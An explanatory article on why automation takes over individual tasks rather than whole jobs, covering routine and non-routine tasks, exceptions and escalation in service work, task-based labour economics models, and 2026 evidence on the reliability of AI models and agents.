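# Why automation proceeds task by task, and why exceptions slow it in service jobs

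## What is a routine task, and what is an exception?

Automation is the use of machines to do work that people did before. Machines usually take over some of the tasks in a job rather than the whole job at once. People do the remaining tasks and handle the unusual cases that the machines cannot. Economists who study this pattern divide tasks into routine and non-routine, and they use "routine" more narrowly than most people do.

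A supermarket cashier scans packaged goods, weighs loose produce, takes payment, checks the age of anyone buying alcohol, deals with items that have lost their barcodes, and occasionally calms a customer who thinks a price is wrong. Scanning follows a rule that anyone could write down (read the code, find the price, add it to the bill), and so does taking payment. Calming a customer follows no such rule, and a cashier who is very good at it may still have little to tell a trainee beyond "stay polite".

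The other tasks combine explicit rules with recognition or judgment. Multiplying the weight of apples by the price per kilo is arithmetic, but somebody first has to see which kind of apple they are. The law on selling alcohol is explicit, and working out an age from a date of birth is subtraction, but somebody has to judge whether a customer looks young enough to be asked for identification and whether the face matches the photograph. A missing barcode sometimes means typing in a number from a list, and sometimes means working out what the item is.

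The usual definitions of routine and non-routine tasks come from Autor, Levy and Murnane's *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), which describes work from a "machine's-eye" view, as a series of tasks such as moving an object, performing a calculation or resolving a discrepancy. A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if people do not understand its rules well enough to put them into computer code. In *The "Task Approach" to Labor Markets* (2013), Autor later defined a task as "a unit of work activity that produces output". A job is a bundle of tasks. Scanning, for example, is one task in a cashier's job. Autor also distinguishes tasks from skills, which are the capabilities a worker brings to them.

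### Knowing more than we can tell

Autor and colleagues explained why some tasks are hard to program by quoting the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who wrote in 1966 that "We can know more than we can tell". One of Polanyi's examples was driving, which nobody learns to do well by studying the theory of the motor car.

The remark marks the line between routine tasks and exceptions because a conventional program follows instructions that someone has to write in advance for each situation. A cashier, or the shop's manual, can tell a programmer how to add up a bill. But the cashier can't say how they recognise a face or hear that a customer is about to lose their temper, so the programmer has no instructions to write. Whether a task is routine doesn't depend on how hard the worker finds it.

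This also means that the line between routine and non-routine tasks depends on the technology of the time. Autor and colleagues described what programmers could specify in 2003, and they mentioned in a footnote that software for recognising patterns was under development. A machine that learns from examples does not need anyone to state the rules, so it can do some tasks that are non-routine by this definition.

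The same paper also distinguishes manual tasks from information-processing tasks, which include dealing with people as well as numbers. Combining the two distinctions gives four categories, and the paper's example of each is below.

| | Routine | Non-routine |
|---|---|---|
| **Manual** | Repetitive assembly | Truck driving |
| **Information-processing** | Calculation | Medical diagnosis |

The labels "routine" and "nonroutine" work best on small pieces of work, but some entries in Autor and colleagues' table are closer to jobs than to tasks. A truck driver, for example, also keeps records, which the table counts as routine. They also give the bank teller as an example of routine customer service, but note that the cash machines that took over many of a teller's functions could not verify a signature or make polite conversation.

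Driving through city traffic counts as non-routine, even though most adults can do it without their full attention, because in 2003 nobody could describe the seeing and steering involved as a set of rules. But part of a taxi driver's work was already routine. The paper mentions on-board computers that choose a taxi's route but leave the steering to the driver.

Cheque processing includes more tasks that are hard to classify. In an earlier study, *Upstairs, Downstairs*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2002) followed the back office of a large American bank, which they call Cabot Bank, as it brought in machines that photographed cheques and read the amounts. Before a cheque could go through the machine, somebody had to remove any staples and paper clips and turn it the right way round. Removing a staple is non-routine because the worker has to see where it is and adjust their fingers to it. Bookkeeping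 is routine, even though people have to learn it, because what they learn is a set of explicit rules.

Checking a deposit can involve both a routine task and an exception. The routine task is comparing the total of the cheques with the figure on the customer's deposit slip, which a computer can do. A mismatch is an exception, and someone or something has to find the cause. The bank may have mistyped an amount, the customer may have listed one wrongly, or a cheque may have gone missing on the way. At Cabot Bank, a person tracked down these errors.

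Reading a handwritten amount is the hardest of these examples to classify. The 2003 paper counts deciphering a scrawled cheque as a non-routine task. The bank study makes a finer distinction. The computer took over reading the amounts on cheques with clear printing or handwriting, while people still read those with poor handwriting. The same work can therefore be routine or an exception, depending on how legibly the cheque was written.

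### Repetitive, low-skilled and boring work

Economists use "routine" differently from everyday speech, where a routine job is one in which the worker does the same thing all day, needs little training, or is bored. Even the people who drew the economists' distinction between routine and other tasks have confused the two meanings.

In 2008 Autor and Michael Handel wanted to measure routine work in the programmer's sense, meaning work that a machine could do by following rules. They added a question to a survey of American households, asking how much of the working day people spent on "short, repetitive tasks". As expected, managers and professionals reported spending little time on such tasks. But workers in food service, cleaning and security reported about as much as clerical workers did, and transport workers reported substantially more, although driving and cleaning are stock examples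 of non-routine work. These jobs are repetitive to the people doing them. A janitor mops one floor much like the next, but a machine has to recognise and work around whatever is on the floor that day. Autor came to regard the question as "naive", and suggests asking workers which concrete tasks they do and having outside experts judge which of those a machine could do by rule.

A task's skill level also doesn't determine whether it is routine. The Boston Fed's *Upstairs, Downstairs* (2002), a shorter account of the same bank, lists mopping a floor, driving through traffic and removing staples as tasks that most people can do with little or no training but that programmers had largely failed to automate. In 1998 the workers who removed staples at the bank earned $9.51 an hour, the lowest rate in the two departments that Autor and colleagues studied. The best keyers, who read bad handwriting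 and typed in the amounts, earned about $13.50. Both groups did non-routine work, but these keyers earned more partly because fast, accurate keyers were harder to find.

Whether a task is boring depends on the worker. Some people enjoy bookkeeping, but that doesn't affect whether someone can write down its rules.

Routine work in the everyday sense and in the technical sense can even change in opposite directions. Eurofound's *Fewer routine jobs but more routine work*, an article from the EU agency that studies working conditions, covers fifteen member states between 1995 and 2015. It uses two indices, each from 0 to 100. The repetitiveness index covers repeated hand or arm movements, short repetitive tasks and monotony. The standardisation index covers whether workers have to meet numerical targets and precise quality standards.

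Over those twenty years, employment moved away from the occupations that scored highest, which by itself lowered average repetitiveness by 1.5 points and standardisation by 1 point. But the levels workers reported still rose, because work within jobs became more routine. Repetitiveness rose by 2.2 points and standardisation by 5.8, from 54 to nearly 60. Managers, professionals and clerical workers were among the groups with the largest increases.

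The apparent contradiction comes from what the indices measure. A manager who has to hit a sales figure every month and report it on the same form has a more routine job in the everyday sense, but those requirements don't spell out how to manage. The two senses of routine are still related. Eurofound points out that in earlier rounds of automation employers standardised the work before mechanising it, and suggests that the same could be happening again. Its figures cannot settle that, because neither index measures whether the rules of the work could be stated.

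A newer survey, which more than 440,000 people across the EU answered in 2022, comes a little closer to what the economists had in mind. Sostero (2025), in *Job tasks in the EU*, reports that 47.7% called their job repetitive to a large or very large extent, and 37.1% said the same about having tasks that strict procedures describe precisely. The question about procedures is the closer of the two, but a procedure can be strict enough for a person and still too vague for a machine. For example, "ask for identification if the customer looks young" is a written rule, but it doesn't specify how to judge whether someone looks young. Sostero also finds surprisingly little difference between occupations in how much routine people report, possibly because the questions are rather subjective, or because the organisation of work may vary more from firm to firm than from job to job. Either way, such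 answers are a poor guide to what a machine could take over.

### The case that does not fit

An exception is a single case rather than a kind of task. It arises when a machine handles most of a task but cannot settle a particular case, which then goes to a person.

Cheque processing shows the difference. Most cheques at Cabot Bank went through the same steps in the same order, but Autor and colleagues report that about 3% needed individual attention and went to a separate department. These included cheques from closed accounts or accounts without enough money, cheques the customer had asked the bank to stop, cheques large enough to need a signature check, and fraudulent cheques. Clearing a cheque was therefore routine in about 97% of cases. The share of cases that go to a person, here about 3%, is the exception rate.

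Calming an angry customer is non-routine every time, so it is not an exception in this sense. Handling an item with no barcode is an ordinary task for a cashier, but it becomes an exception once a machine does the scanning, because the machine's rule only works on items with barcodes.

Exceptions arise in at least two ways. Some are deliberate. Cabot Bank, for example, had clerks check the signature on any cheque for more than $2,000, whether or not anything looked wrong with it. Others arise because software built from explicit rules can typically handle only the problems its programmer foresaw. A cheque whose amount the software cannot read goes to a person for a similar reason, although the bank used the word "exception" only for the cheques that went upstairs.

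Mistakes that the software doesn't detect are not counted as exceptions. The bank's software sometimes misread an amount and continued processing, and the error went unnoticed until an employee or a customer caught it. A low exception rate can therefore mean that the software handles most cases correctly, or that it accepts readings it should have flagged for a person to check.

Escalation means passing a case from the machine to a person, after which it may be passed on again. When the software at Cabot Bank failed to recognise the amount on a cheque, the image went to a high-speed keyer, who looked only at the figures. If the keyer was unsure, the image went on to a low-speed keyer, who looked at the whole cheque and compared the figures with the amount in words. Upstairs, before the bank reorganised the work, a cheque could pass through three or four levels for a different reason. A clerk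 could see that a signature did not match but had no authority to decide what to do about it.

Exceptions are a particular nuisance in service jobs. The International Labour Organisation's standard list of occupations has a group called "service and sales workers" that includes shop assistants, waiters, care workers and childcare workers, as Sostero notes. A wider definition is more useful for studying exceptions. It covers all jobs whose product is something done for a customer, including those of bank clerks, telephone agents and taxi drivers. A factory can often scrap a part that its machine rejects, but if the handwriting on a customer's cheque is bad, somebody at the bank has to deal with it, usually while the customer is waiting for the money.

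The broadest of these terms is "human in the loop". It means that a person must act on what the machine does, check it, or at least be able to correct it. Escalation is one form of this, in which the person handles only the cases that the machine hands over. A shop could instead have an employee approve every sale, or have one stand near a row of machines and step in when something looks wrong. The shop has to pay the employee by the machines even if they go an hour without stepping in.

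## Why do firms automate tasks and not whole jobs?

A firm has a reason to automate a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Hardly any firm can buy a machine that does a whole job, so firms buy machines for some tasks and keep people for the rest. Economists have built several models of this choice, mainly to work out what happens to workers whose tasks are automated.

### Cheaper computers and the work they could not do

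Autor and colleagues set out one such model in 2003, in the paper that distinguished routine from non-routine tasks. The falling price of computers drives the model, which also needs three assumptions. First, computers replace people more easily in routine tasks than in non-routine ones. Second, routine and non-routine tasks are imperfect substitutes, so a firm short of one can only partly make up for it with the other. Third, more routine work makes non-routine work more productive, as when a thorough search of past cases improves a lawyer's argument.

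The model puts these assumptions into a production function, a formula for how much output a given amount of work yields:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−b) × L_N^b

Q is output. L_R is the routine work that people do, C is the routine work that computers do, and L_N is non-routine work, which only people do. The model measures work by what it achieves rather than by the hour, so a fast clerk supplies more of it in an hour than a slow one. The exponent b is between 0 and 1, and 1% more non-routine work raises output by about b%.

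The model adds routine labor (L_R) and computers (C) together because it treats a computer as a perfect substitute for a person in routine work. This is a simplification, and Autor and colleagues note that computers only have to be better substitutes in routine tasks than in non-routine ones. Non-routine labor (L_N) multiplies the rest, so if nobody does any non-routine work, output is zero however many computers the firm owns.

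Suppose b is 0.5, which makes output the square root of the product of routine and non-routine input. With 100 units of each, output is 100. If computers raise routine input to 400 while non-routine input stays at 100, output doubles to 200. The marginal product of non-routine labour (the extra output from one more unit of it) also doubles, from 0.5 to 1, while that of routine input halves, from 0.5 to 0.25.

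Wages in the model follow these marginal products. No firm will pay a clerk more for a unit of routine work than it pays for the same unit from a computer, so when the price of computing halves from 0.5 to 0.25, the routine wage halves too. At the old wages, a worker who can supply either one unit of routine work or half a unit of non-routine work earns 0.5 in the routine job or 0.25 in the non-routine job. At the new wages, the routine job pays 0.25 and the non-routine job pays 0.5, so the worker switches. Firms therefore use more routine input than before, while people do less of it.

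### Which costs less, the person or the machine?

Later models drop the division into two kinds of task. *Tasks at work* (Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo, 2025) describes a model in which production takes many tasks, and each one goes to whichever type of worker or machine does it at the lowest cost. The cost of using a worker is the wage divided by how much of the task they get done, and the cost of using a machine is calculated the same way. Daron Acemoglu and David Autor developed an earlier version of this model in 2011, with three levels of skill.

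For example, suppose a shop pays a cashier £12 an hour to scan 600 items an hour, which costs 2p an item. A machine that costs £4 an hour and scans 400 items an hour costs 1p an item, so the shop automates the scanning even though the cashier is faster. If cashiers earned £5 an hour, they would cost about 0.8p an item and would keep the task. The machine can't settle complaints, so a person does that at any wage.

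Whether a task is routine therefore only partly explains whether a firm automates it. A firm may leave a routine task to people because their labor is cheap, and in this model it will also automate a task nobody can write rules for if a machine can do it at a lower cost.

In the model, people and machines are perfect substitutes within a task. Acemoglu and colleagues defend this as a simplification, and note that their results still hold if machines need operators, as long as the operators do only a small share of the work. Exceptions can make that share large. If one item in twenty needs a minute of an employee's time at £12 an hour, each of those items costs an extra 20p, which adds 1p to the average. The machine now costs 2p an item, the same as the cashier, so the shop has no reason to buy it.

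### Displacement, productivity and new tasks

Automating a task affects workers in two ways. The displacement effect is the loss of tasks that people used to do, which lowers the demand for their labour. The productivity effect works in the other direction: production gets cheaper, output grows, and firms need more of the tasks that people still do. In the simplest version of the model in *Tasks at work*, where displaced workers don't compete for anyone else's tasks, the two combine as follows for any group of workers:

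% change in wage = (% change in output − % of the group's tasks lost) ÷ λ

Lambda (λ) measures how easily the economy can use more of one task in place of another. The chapter's basic model sets λ below 1, which means that tasks don't replace each other very easily. If λ is 0.5 and output rises by 2%, wages fall by 6% for a group that loses 5% of its tasks and rise by 4% for a group that loses none.

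The productivity effect depends on how much money the machine saves. If a cashier costs 2p per item scanned, a machine that costs 1.9p and one that costs 0.1p would both replace the cashier at that task, but the first would save very little. Acemoglu and Restrepo call low-saving machines like the first "so-so" automation. Their 2022 paper, *A task-based approach to inequality*, concludes that workers have more to fear from so-so machines than from brilliant ones, because brilliant machines at least create a lot of demand for the work that remains.

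One good reason to model tasks is that a model in which workers lose them can account for falling wages. Older models treated a new technology as making one type of worker more productive at everything. In such a model, technology that favours graduates can leave other workers behind, but it should never make them poorer. Yet the real wages of American men with little education have fallen over the past four decades.

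If automation were the only kind of technical change, labour's share of national income would keep shrinking, but new tasks raise it. Advances in X-ray technology created the occupation of radiology, and smartphones with satellite positioning created new driving and delivery jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that new tasks roughly offset the displacement of workers by automation in the United States for four decades after the Second World War, but that since the 1980s displacement has been rapid and new tasks have offset little of it.

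The handbook chapter estimates the effects of automation and new tasks from 1980 to 2016 by comparing 500 groups of American workers defined by education, sex, age, race and country of birth. When a group lost 10% of its tasks to automation, its wages fell by 12% relative to other groups, and its hours of work per person fell by 8.2%. When a group gained 10% in new tasks, its relative wages rose by 8.5% and its hours by 26%. Automation and new tasks together account for 67% to 84% of the changes in wages between groups. Because these estimates compare groups with one another, they leave out any effect automation had on everyone's wages, including the productivity effect.

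These models explain how wages and jobs adjust as long as people still have work to do. They can't show that people always will, because each is built on that assumption. In the 2003 formula, computers never do non-routine tasks, and Acemoglu and colleagues assume that every group of workers has some tasks that no machine, and no other group, can do.

### What happened to American jobs after 1960

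To test the 2003 model, Autor and colleagues needed data on the tasks people did at work, but employment statistics record occupations but not tasks. They took the task data from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which US Department of Labor examiners observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations. They then matched these ratings to census and household survey data on who worked in which occupation between 1960 and 1998.

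They chose five ratings to stand for five kinds of task. For non-routine information-processing, they used the mathematics a job requires (analytic work) and the responsibility for directing and planning (interpersonal work). For routine information-processing, they used the need to meet "set limits, tolerances, or standards". Finger dexterity stood for routine manual work, and coordination of eye, hand and foot for non-routine manual work.

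Some of these measures are imprecise. Pulling a staple out of a cheque is a non-routine task, but it counts as routine work on this measure because it takes finger dexterity. The dictionary's coverage of service jobs was also limited, as Autor and colleagues acknowledge.

The ratings have no natural unit, so the study expresses each one as a percentile of its 1960 distribution, with an average of 50 in that year. Routine information-processing and routine manual work were both still growing during the 1960s, before computers could have had much effect. Between 1970 and 1998, routine information-processing fell by 8.7 points and routine manual work by 4.3, while analytic work rose by 6.8 points and interpersonal work by 11.5.

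Both the timing and the pattern across industries support the model. Industries that adopted computers fastest also moved furthest from routine to non-routine work. This link was absent in the 1960s and tended to strengthen in each later decade. Industries that relied more on routine work in 1960 later adopted more computers. If routine tasks made up 10 percentage points more of an industry's work in 1960, the share of its workers using a computer in 1997 was predicted to be about 13 points higher. Still, the routine share explained only about a tenth of the variation in adoption between industries.

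The shift away from routine tasks happened even among workers with the same level of education, particularly those who had finished high school or had some college. A rise in the number of graduates looking for work could also have produced more analytic jobs, even without computers, but it would not by itself explain the shift within these groups.

The most useful comparison here is between the dictionary's 1977 and 1991 editions, because it shows how work changed within occupations that kept their names. The occupations that adopted computers fastest also shifted most from routine to non-routine information processing, though routine manual work showed no such pattern. The paper's example is secretaries, who were described in a 1976 government careers handbook as relieving their employers of routine duties, mostly by typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000, many were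 training new staff and doing research on the internet.

Autor and colleagues estimated that these shifts could explain 60% of the growth in demand for graduates from 1970 to 1998, with almost half of that coming from changes inside occupations. These numbers are rough. The detailed calculation that includes changes inside occupations covers only 1980 to 1998. It gives a range of 60% to 90%, and the share from changes inside occupations is almost 40%. Autor and colleagues call this calculation illustrative, partly because it treats computers as the cause of the change in tasks, when firms decide on both together.

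Ten years later, Autor and Price (2013) extended the series to 2009 in *The Changing Task Composition of the US Labor Market*. Because the census classification had changed, they had to recalculate the older figures, which differ slightly from the originals.

| Kind of task | 1960 | 1980 | 2000 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine information-processing | 50.0 | 51.2 | 42.6 | 39.5 |
| Routine manual | 50.0 | 54.9 | 47.6 | 45.2 |
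| Non-routine analytic | 50.0 | 57.5 | 64.2 | 63.9 |
| Non-routine interpersonal | 50.0 | 57.9 | 66.4 | 66.7 |
| Non-routine manual | 50.0 | 45.2 | 42.5 | 43.1 |

Routine work kept falling, as the model predicts, and it fell much more steeply for women. Their routine information-processing dropped from 56.6 in 1980 to 36.9 in 2009, while men's dropped from 46.9 to 40.3. Non-routine manual work, which had been declining since at least 1960, rose slightly after 2000.

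The values in the analytic and interpersonal rows unexpectedly stopped rising after 2000. Under the 2003 model, both should have kept growing because computers were still getting cheaper. Autor and Price had no explanation for this and said it needed more study.

### One occupation in sixty years

If machines mostly take over tasks rather than whole jobs, automation should rarely eliminate an occupation. Bessen (2016), in *How Computer Automation Affects Occupations*, examined what had happened by 2010 to the 271 detailed occupations in the 1950 US census. Many had disappeared, often because people no longer wanted the service, as with boarding-house keepers, and sometimes because a new technology had made it obsolete, as with telegraph operators. Bessen attributed only one disappearance, that of the lift operator, largely to automation.

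Fox News' *Machines have only completely stolen one US occupation since 1950* reports on Bessen's research, which found that 32 occupations disappeared because demand fell, five because they became obsolete and one, lift operator, because of automation. The automatic lift dates from 1900, but Americans took another five decades to feel comfortable in one.

An occupation can lose nine tenths of its workers and still count as surviving. There are far fewer telephone operators and typesetters than there used to be, for instance. The count also stops in 2010, and Bessen allowed that new artificial intelligence might one day automate whole jobs, though probably not more than a few occupations in the near future.

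Whether an occupation grows or shrinks when machines take over most of its tasks depends partly on how much more customers buy as the price falls. During the nineteenth century, machines took over more than 98% of the labour needed to weave a yard of cloth, yet the number of weavers rose. Cloth became so cheap that people bought far more of it, and each extra yard still needed a little of a weaver's time. If machines had taken over all of the labour, higher demand for cloth would not have kept weavers employed.

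Typesetters fared worse. In the 1980s, publishing software automated part of setting a page, which made it easier for graphic designers to lay out pages themselves than to send drawings back and forth with typesetters. Designers took over the remaining work, and their numbers grew.

Bessen found both patterns in American data from 1980 to 2013. Employment grew faster in occupations that used computers more, by about 1.7% a year at the average level of use. But much of that growth was offset by lost employment in other occupations in the same industry, and the net gain was only about 0.45% a year. Computer use is a crude measure of automation, since a person can use a computer all day without automating any of their tasks.

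### Why service jobs grew, and then stopped growing

By the 1990s, American employment was growing in well-paid professional jobs and in badly paid service jobs, while clerical and factory jobs in the middle shrank. Economists call this job polarisation. The 2003 model easily explains the growth in professional jobs, because computers make analytic work more valuable. The growth in service jobs is harder to explain, because computers give cleaners and cooks little direct help.

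In *The Growth of Low-Skill Service Jobs and the Polarization of the US Labor Market* (2013), David Autor and David Dorn offered an explanation of how employment and pay in service jobs can both rise when routine work is automated. Clerks and machine operators without degrees who lose routine work can seldom move into a profession. They can more easily move into cleaning, catering or personal care, where the tasks are manual and non-routine and so were hard to automate. This influx alone would push down wages in those jobs. But goods do not replace services such as haircuts, so when automation makes goods cheaper, people keep buying services and may spend some of the money they save on more of them.

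Autor and Dorn tested this by comparing local US labour markets. Places that had specialised in routine work adopted more computers, and their service employment grew more. The slight rise in non-routine manual work that Autor and Price found after 2000 is consistent with this explanation.

The pattern has since ended. In *Technological Disruption in the US Labor Market*, Deming, Ong and Summers (2024) find that employment has recently fallen in low-paid and middle-paid occupations and grown only in highly paid ones. The number of jobs for home health aides, cleaners, food workers, barbers and similar workers stopped growing around 2010. They think this is probably because labour became more expensive. That would fit the cost rule, under which higher wages make machines worth buying for more tasks, but it would fit equally well with customers buying fewer services because prices rose.

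The United States had 850,000 fewer retail sales workers in 2023 than in 2013, a fall of 25%, while the economy added more than 19 million jobs. Deming and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to online retail, which also created jobs for delivery drivers and people who fill orders. An online shop needs no assistants on a shop floor, so service jobs can be lost even when firms don't automate their tasks one at a time.

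### Who gets the tasks that are left?

A model that assigns tasks to people or machines doesn't determine which of the remaining tasks belong in the same job. Suppose a shop automates its scanning. It could keep a cashier at every till, each with less to do, or have one employee handle the awkward items from six tills and another deal with complaints. The tasks are the same in both cases, but the jobs differ, and the number of employees may too. The 2003 formula doesn't distinguish between these arrangements because it includes all of this work in L_N.

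Bessen objects to the 2003 model, arguing that conclusions about tasks do not automatically apply to occupations. Firms hire people to do a bundle of related tasks partly because the skills of an occupation are costly to learn and hard to divide. Once a firm has trained someone to do one of the tasks, it may as well have them do the others.

*Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, a 2026 working paper, tries to explain which tasks firms combine into one job. It describes a trade-off. If an expert also does the simple tasks, the firm pays an expert's wage for simple work. If someone else does them, that person has to spend time reconstructing what the expert has already done. A machine with standardised interfaces tends to split a job in two, while one that only works well when used by someone who knows the case can increase the range of tasks in a job.

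Because handing work over has a cost, firms may not assign each task to whoever does it most cheaply. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model production as a sequence of steps, in which AI can carry out several neighbouring steps as a chain. A person might do a middle step better, but bringing them in would mean stopping the chain, explaining the case and starting again. Letting the AI do that step less well can be cheaper.

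How tasks are bundled also affects what workers earn. Garicano, Li and Wu point out in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets price jobs rather than tasks, so AI's effect on an occupation depends on how costly it is to separate the tasks AI can do from the rest. Automation can also help some workers and hurt others within the same occupation. In Freund and Mann's (2025) model, from *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI*, workers differ in how good they are at each task, and automation changes which skills the job rewards. A cashier who was quick at the till but impatient with customers would lose from automated scanning, while a slower, more patient colleague could gain.

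## Can machines now do non-routine tasks?

In 2003 there was a simple argument that machines could not do non-routine tasks:

1. A machine can do a task only by following explicit rules.
2. A person has to supply those rules.
3. Nobody can state the rules of a non-routine task.
4. So a machine cannot do a non-routine task.

Autor and colleagues presented this as a limit only "at present", but other economists were not always so careful. *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Machines in Economics* (Susskind, 2017) distinguishes two versions of the claim. The weak version is that machines are better at routine tasks than at non-routine ones, and the strong version is that they can't do non-routine tasks at all. Papers often switch between the two, but Susskind finds that their models mostly depend on the strong one.

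With machine learning, people still have to write the learning program, but they no longer have to supply the rules for the task itself. Autor (2014), in *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, illustrates this with the task of recognising a chair. A programmer might define a chair as an object with legs, arms, a seat and a back, but some chairs have no back. If the programmer makes the back optional, the definition also includes tables. With machine learning, the programmer instead gives the computer a large collection of pictures that people have labelled, and the software works out statistically which features make the label "chair" more likely. It can then label pictures it has never processed before.

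### Whose rules does the machine follow?

Autor argued that these systems infer the rules that people apply but cannot state. On this view, the distinction between routine and non-routine tasks still holds, because a task that a machine learns to do was more routine than people had realised.

Susskind disagrees, because many systems don't seem to use human rules. One system learned to identify skin cancer from 129,450 images and matched the accuracy of 21 dermatologists, but nothing in its training required it to examine a mole the way they do. *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (Susskind, 2018), a revised version of the argument, uses DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo, as its main example. In its second game against the champion Lee Sedol, AlphaGo played a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which experts considered an awful move, and won the game. A later version,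 AlphaGo Zero, trained for three days only by playing against itself, so it had no human games from which to infer human rules.

Susskind would therefore ask whether a task is "routinisable", meaning that a machine could do it by following some routine, whether or not people do it that way. Routine tasks in the 2003 sense are a special case of routinisable tasks. The disagreement matters for workers because economists had been counting on there being many tasks that machines could not do, and Susskind expects their number to shrink.

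The term "routinisable" has very little predictive value, because usually the only way to find out that a task is routinisable is to build a machine that does it. The old test was wrong about the limits of machines, but anyone could apply it in advance by asking a worker to write down the rules.

Trained systems also have a version of Polanyi's problem. As Autor noted, they can't show programmers why they produce the results they do. If a conventional program rejects a good cheque, a programmer can find the rule responsible and change it. A trained system has no such rule, so its mistakes are harder to fix one at a time.

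### Driving and handwriting

The 2003 paper classed driving as a non-routine task. A year later, in a book that Susskind quotes, Levy and Murnane described a bakery truck driver turning left across oncoming traffic. They wrote that it was "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" behind the driver's behaviour.

By 2014 Google had a car that could make such turns, but Autor was not very impressed and compared it to "a train running on invisible tracks". The car checked what its sensors detected against maps that engineers had prepared by hand. If a police officer was directing traffic where the map showed a signal, the human operator had to take over.

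Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, now carries passengers without a human driver. Its service reached 14 American cities in September 2026, according to Compton (2026), in *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*. Waymo provided 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day, according to Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*.

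Autor's comparison still has some force. A person who learns to drive in Nashville can also drive in the next town, while Waymo opens its service one area at a time. In October 2026 it added nearly 250 square miles across five places (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). Those boundaries also depend on regulators and where the customers are, so they only roughly indicate where the cars could drive. A driverless car may also still get help from remote staff.

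The paper also classed reading scrawled handwriting as non-routine. By 2017, Susskind could point to a phone app that read and solved handwritten equations. But in a test reported in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), reading text in images, including handwriting and distorted lettering, was still among the tasks that AI models did least accurately and people found easiest.

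Autor's wider forecast was half right. He called the obstacles to automating flexibility, judgment and common sense "immense", which now looks too pessimistic. But he also described the learning systems of 2014 as sometimes uncannily accurate, usually so-so, and occasionally baffling. IBM's Watson, for instance, beat the human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but gave Toronto as an answer in a category about US cities. Autor reported two predictions from computer scientists, both of which have proved partly correct. Some expected such systems to match or overtake people, while others thought they would be right on average but miss many of the most important exceptions.

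Susskind's forecast that machines would keep taking over non-routine tasks has held up well, though the example of restaurant tablets is weak. In 2013, the year Autor and Dorn listed taking orders as hard to automate, two American restaurant chains announced that they would install 100,000 tablets for ordering and paying. A tablet doesn't have to understand what a customer says, because the customer enters the order instead of the waiter.

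### What AI can do at the end of 2026

The 2003 paper quoted the computer scientist Patrick Winston, who said that the language programs of the day could not handle idioms, metaphors or ungrammatical sentences. Large language models, which learn from enormous amounts of text, now handle all three. They also do work that anyone would have called non-routine. Kelly and colleagues mention a gold-medal performance at the world finals of a university programming contest and a computer-checked proof of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers.

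Agents, models that use tools such as a web browser or a code editor to carry out a series of steps, have more uneven results. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures how much they help the company's own researchers. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents complete 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They succeed at 79% of checks on training runs but fail 75% of complex coding tasks involving inference (running a trained model).

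Performance on tests can also be a poor guide to performance at work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time on benchmarks with the length OpenAI and Google observe in their own work, and finds the benchmark figures 33 and 41 times longer. Those figures are extrapolated from a different index of ability, so the exact ratios may be off, but the conversion alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from the evaluation group METR, reports both rapid progress and growing difficulty in measuring it.

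### Usually right and always right

A machine that can do a task may still not do it every time. This difference matters in service jobs, where a shop might have a machine do the same task thousands of times a day. *Humanity's First Exam*, published by Google researchers in November 2026, measures this difference with questions that are easy for people. In one, the machine must count the coffee mugs in the foreground of a scene that have no steam rising from them. In another, it must name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

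The researchers wrote new questions and kept those that at least one existing model got wrong at least once. Four people then tried each original question without a calculator or a search engine, and the question stayed in only if three of them got it right. Each original has three variants, which change details such as the names or the layout but need the same reasoning. After further checks, 136 families of four questions remained, or 544 questions in all.

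Eighteen models answered every question six times. The five best were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. Kelly and colleagues also used the six tries to calculate how often a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, for 16 right answers out of 16. The same five models averaged 86% on this stricter measure. Results for some of the 18 models are below.

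| Model | Right on one try | Right four times out of four | Right on all 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

When errors are independent, even a small error rate adds up quickly. A model that is right 97.8% of the time would get 16 out of 16 only about 70% of the time (0.978^16 ≈ 0.70). GPT-6.2 Astra does much better because its mistakes are concentrated on a few questions that it nearly always gets wrong.

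Across all the models, about half of the shortfall comes from questions a model missed on all six tries, and half from questions it sometimes got right. A firm can catch many of the inconsistent mistakes by running the model twice and comparing the answers, but this won't catch a mistake the model makes the same way both times.

Kelly and colleagues conclude that the best models rarely lack the ability to do these tasks, because they get at least one of the 16 answers right in nearly every family. This test is easy to pass, since a model can solve one of the four questions and fail the other three every time. In one spatial reasoning family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same variant, so on that question at least, they seem to lack the ability rather than use it inconsistently.

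About 73% of the wrong answers came from errors in visual perception, mostly misjudging a position or direction, or miscounting objects. Some of this is expected because 58% of the questions include an image, but longer reasoning also helps much less with visual questions. When Gemini 4 Carbon went from low to high reasoning effort, its score on the 16-try measure rose from 55% to 97.5% for mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 67% to 70% for visual ones.

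These results don't show that people are more reliable. On the original questions in the final test, a single person was right 90.8% of the time, below the best models, and nobody asked people the same question 16 times. The test also uses questions that earlier models had failed, so the scores don't give an error rate for ordinary work.

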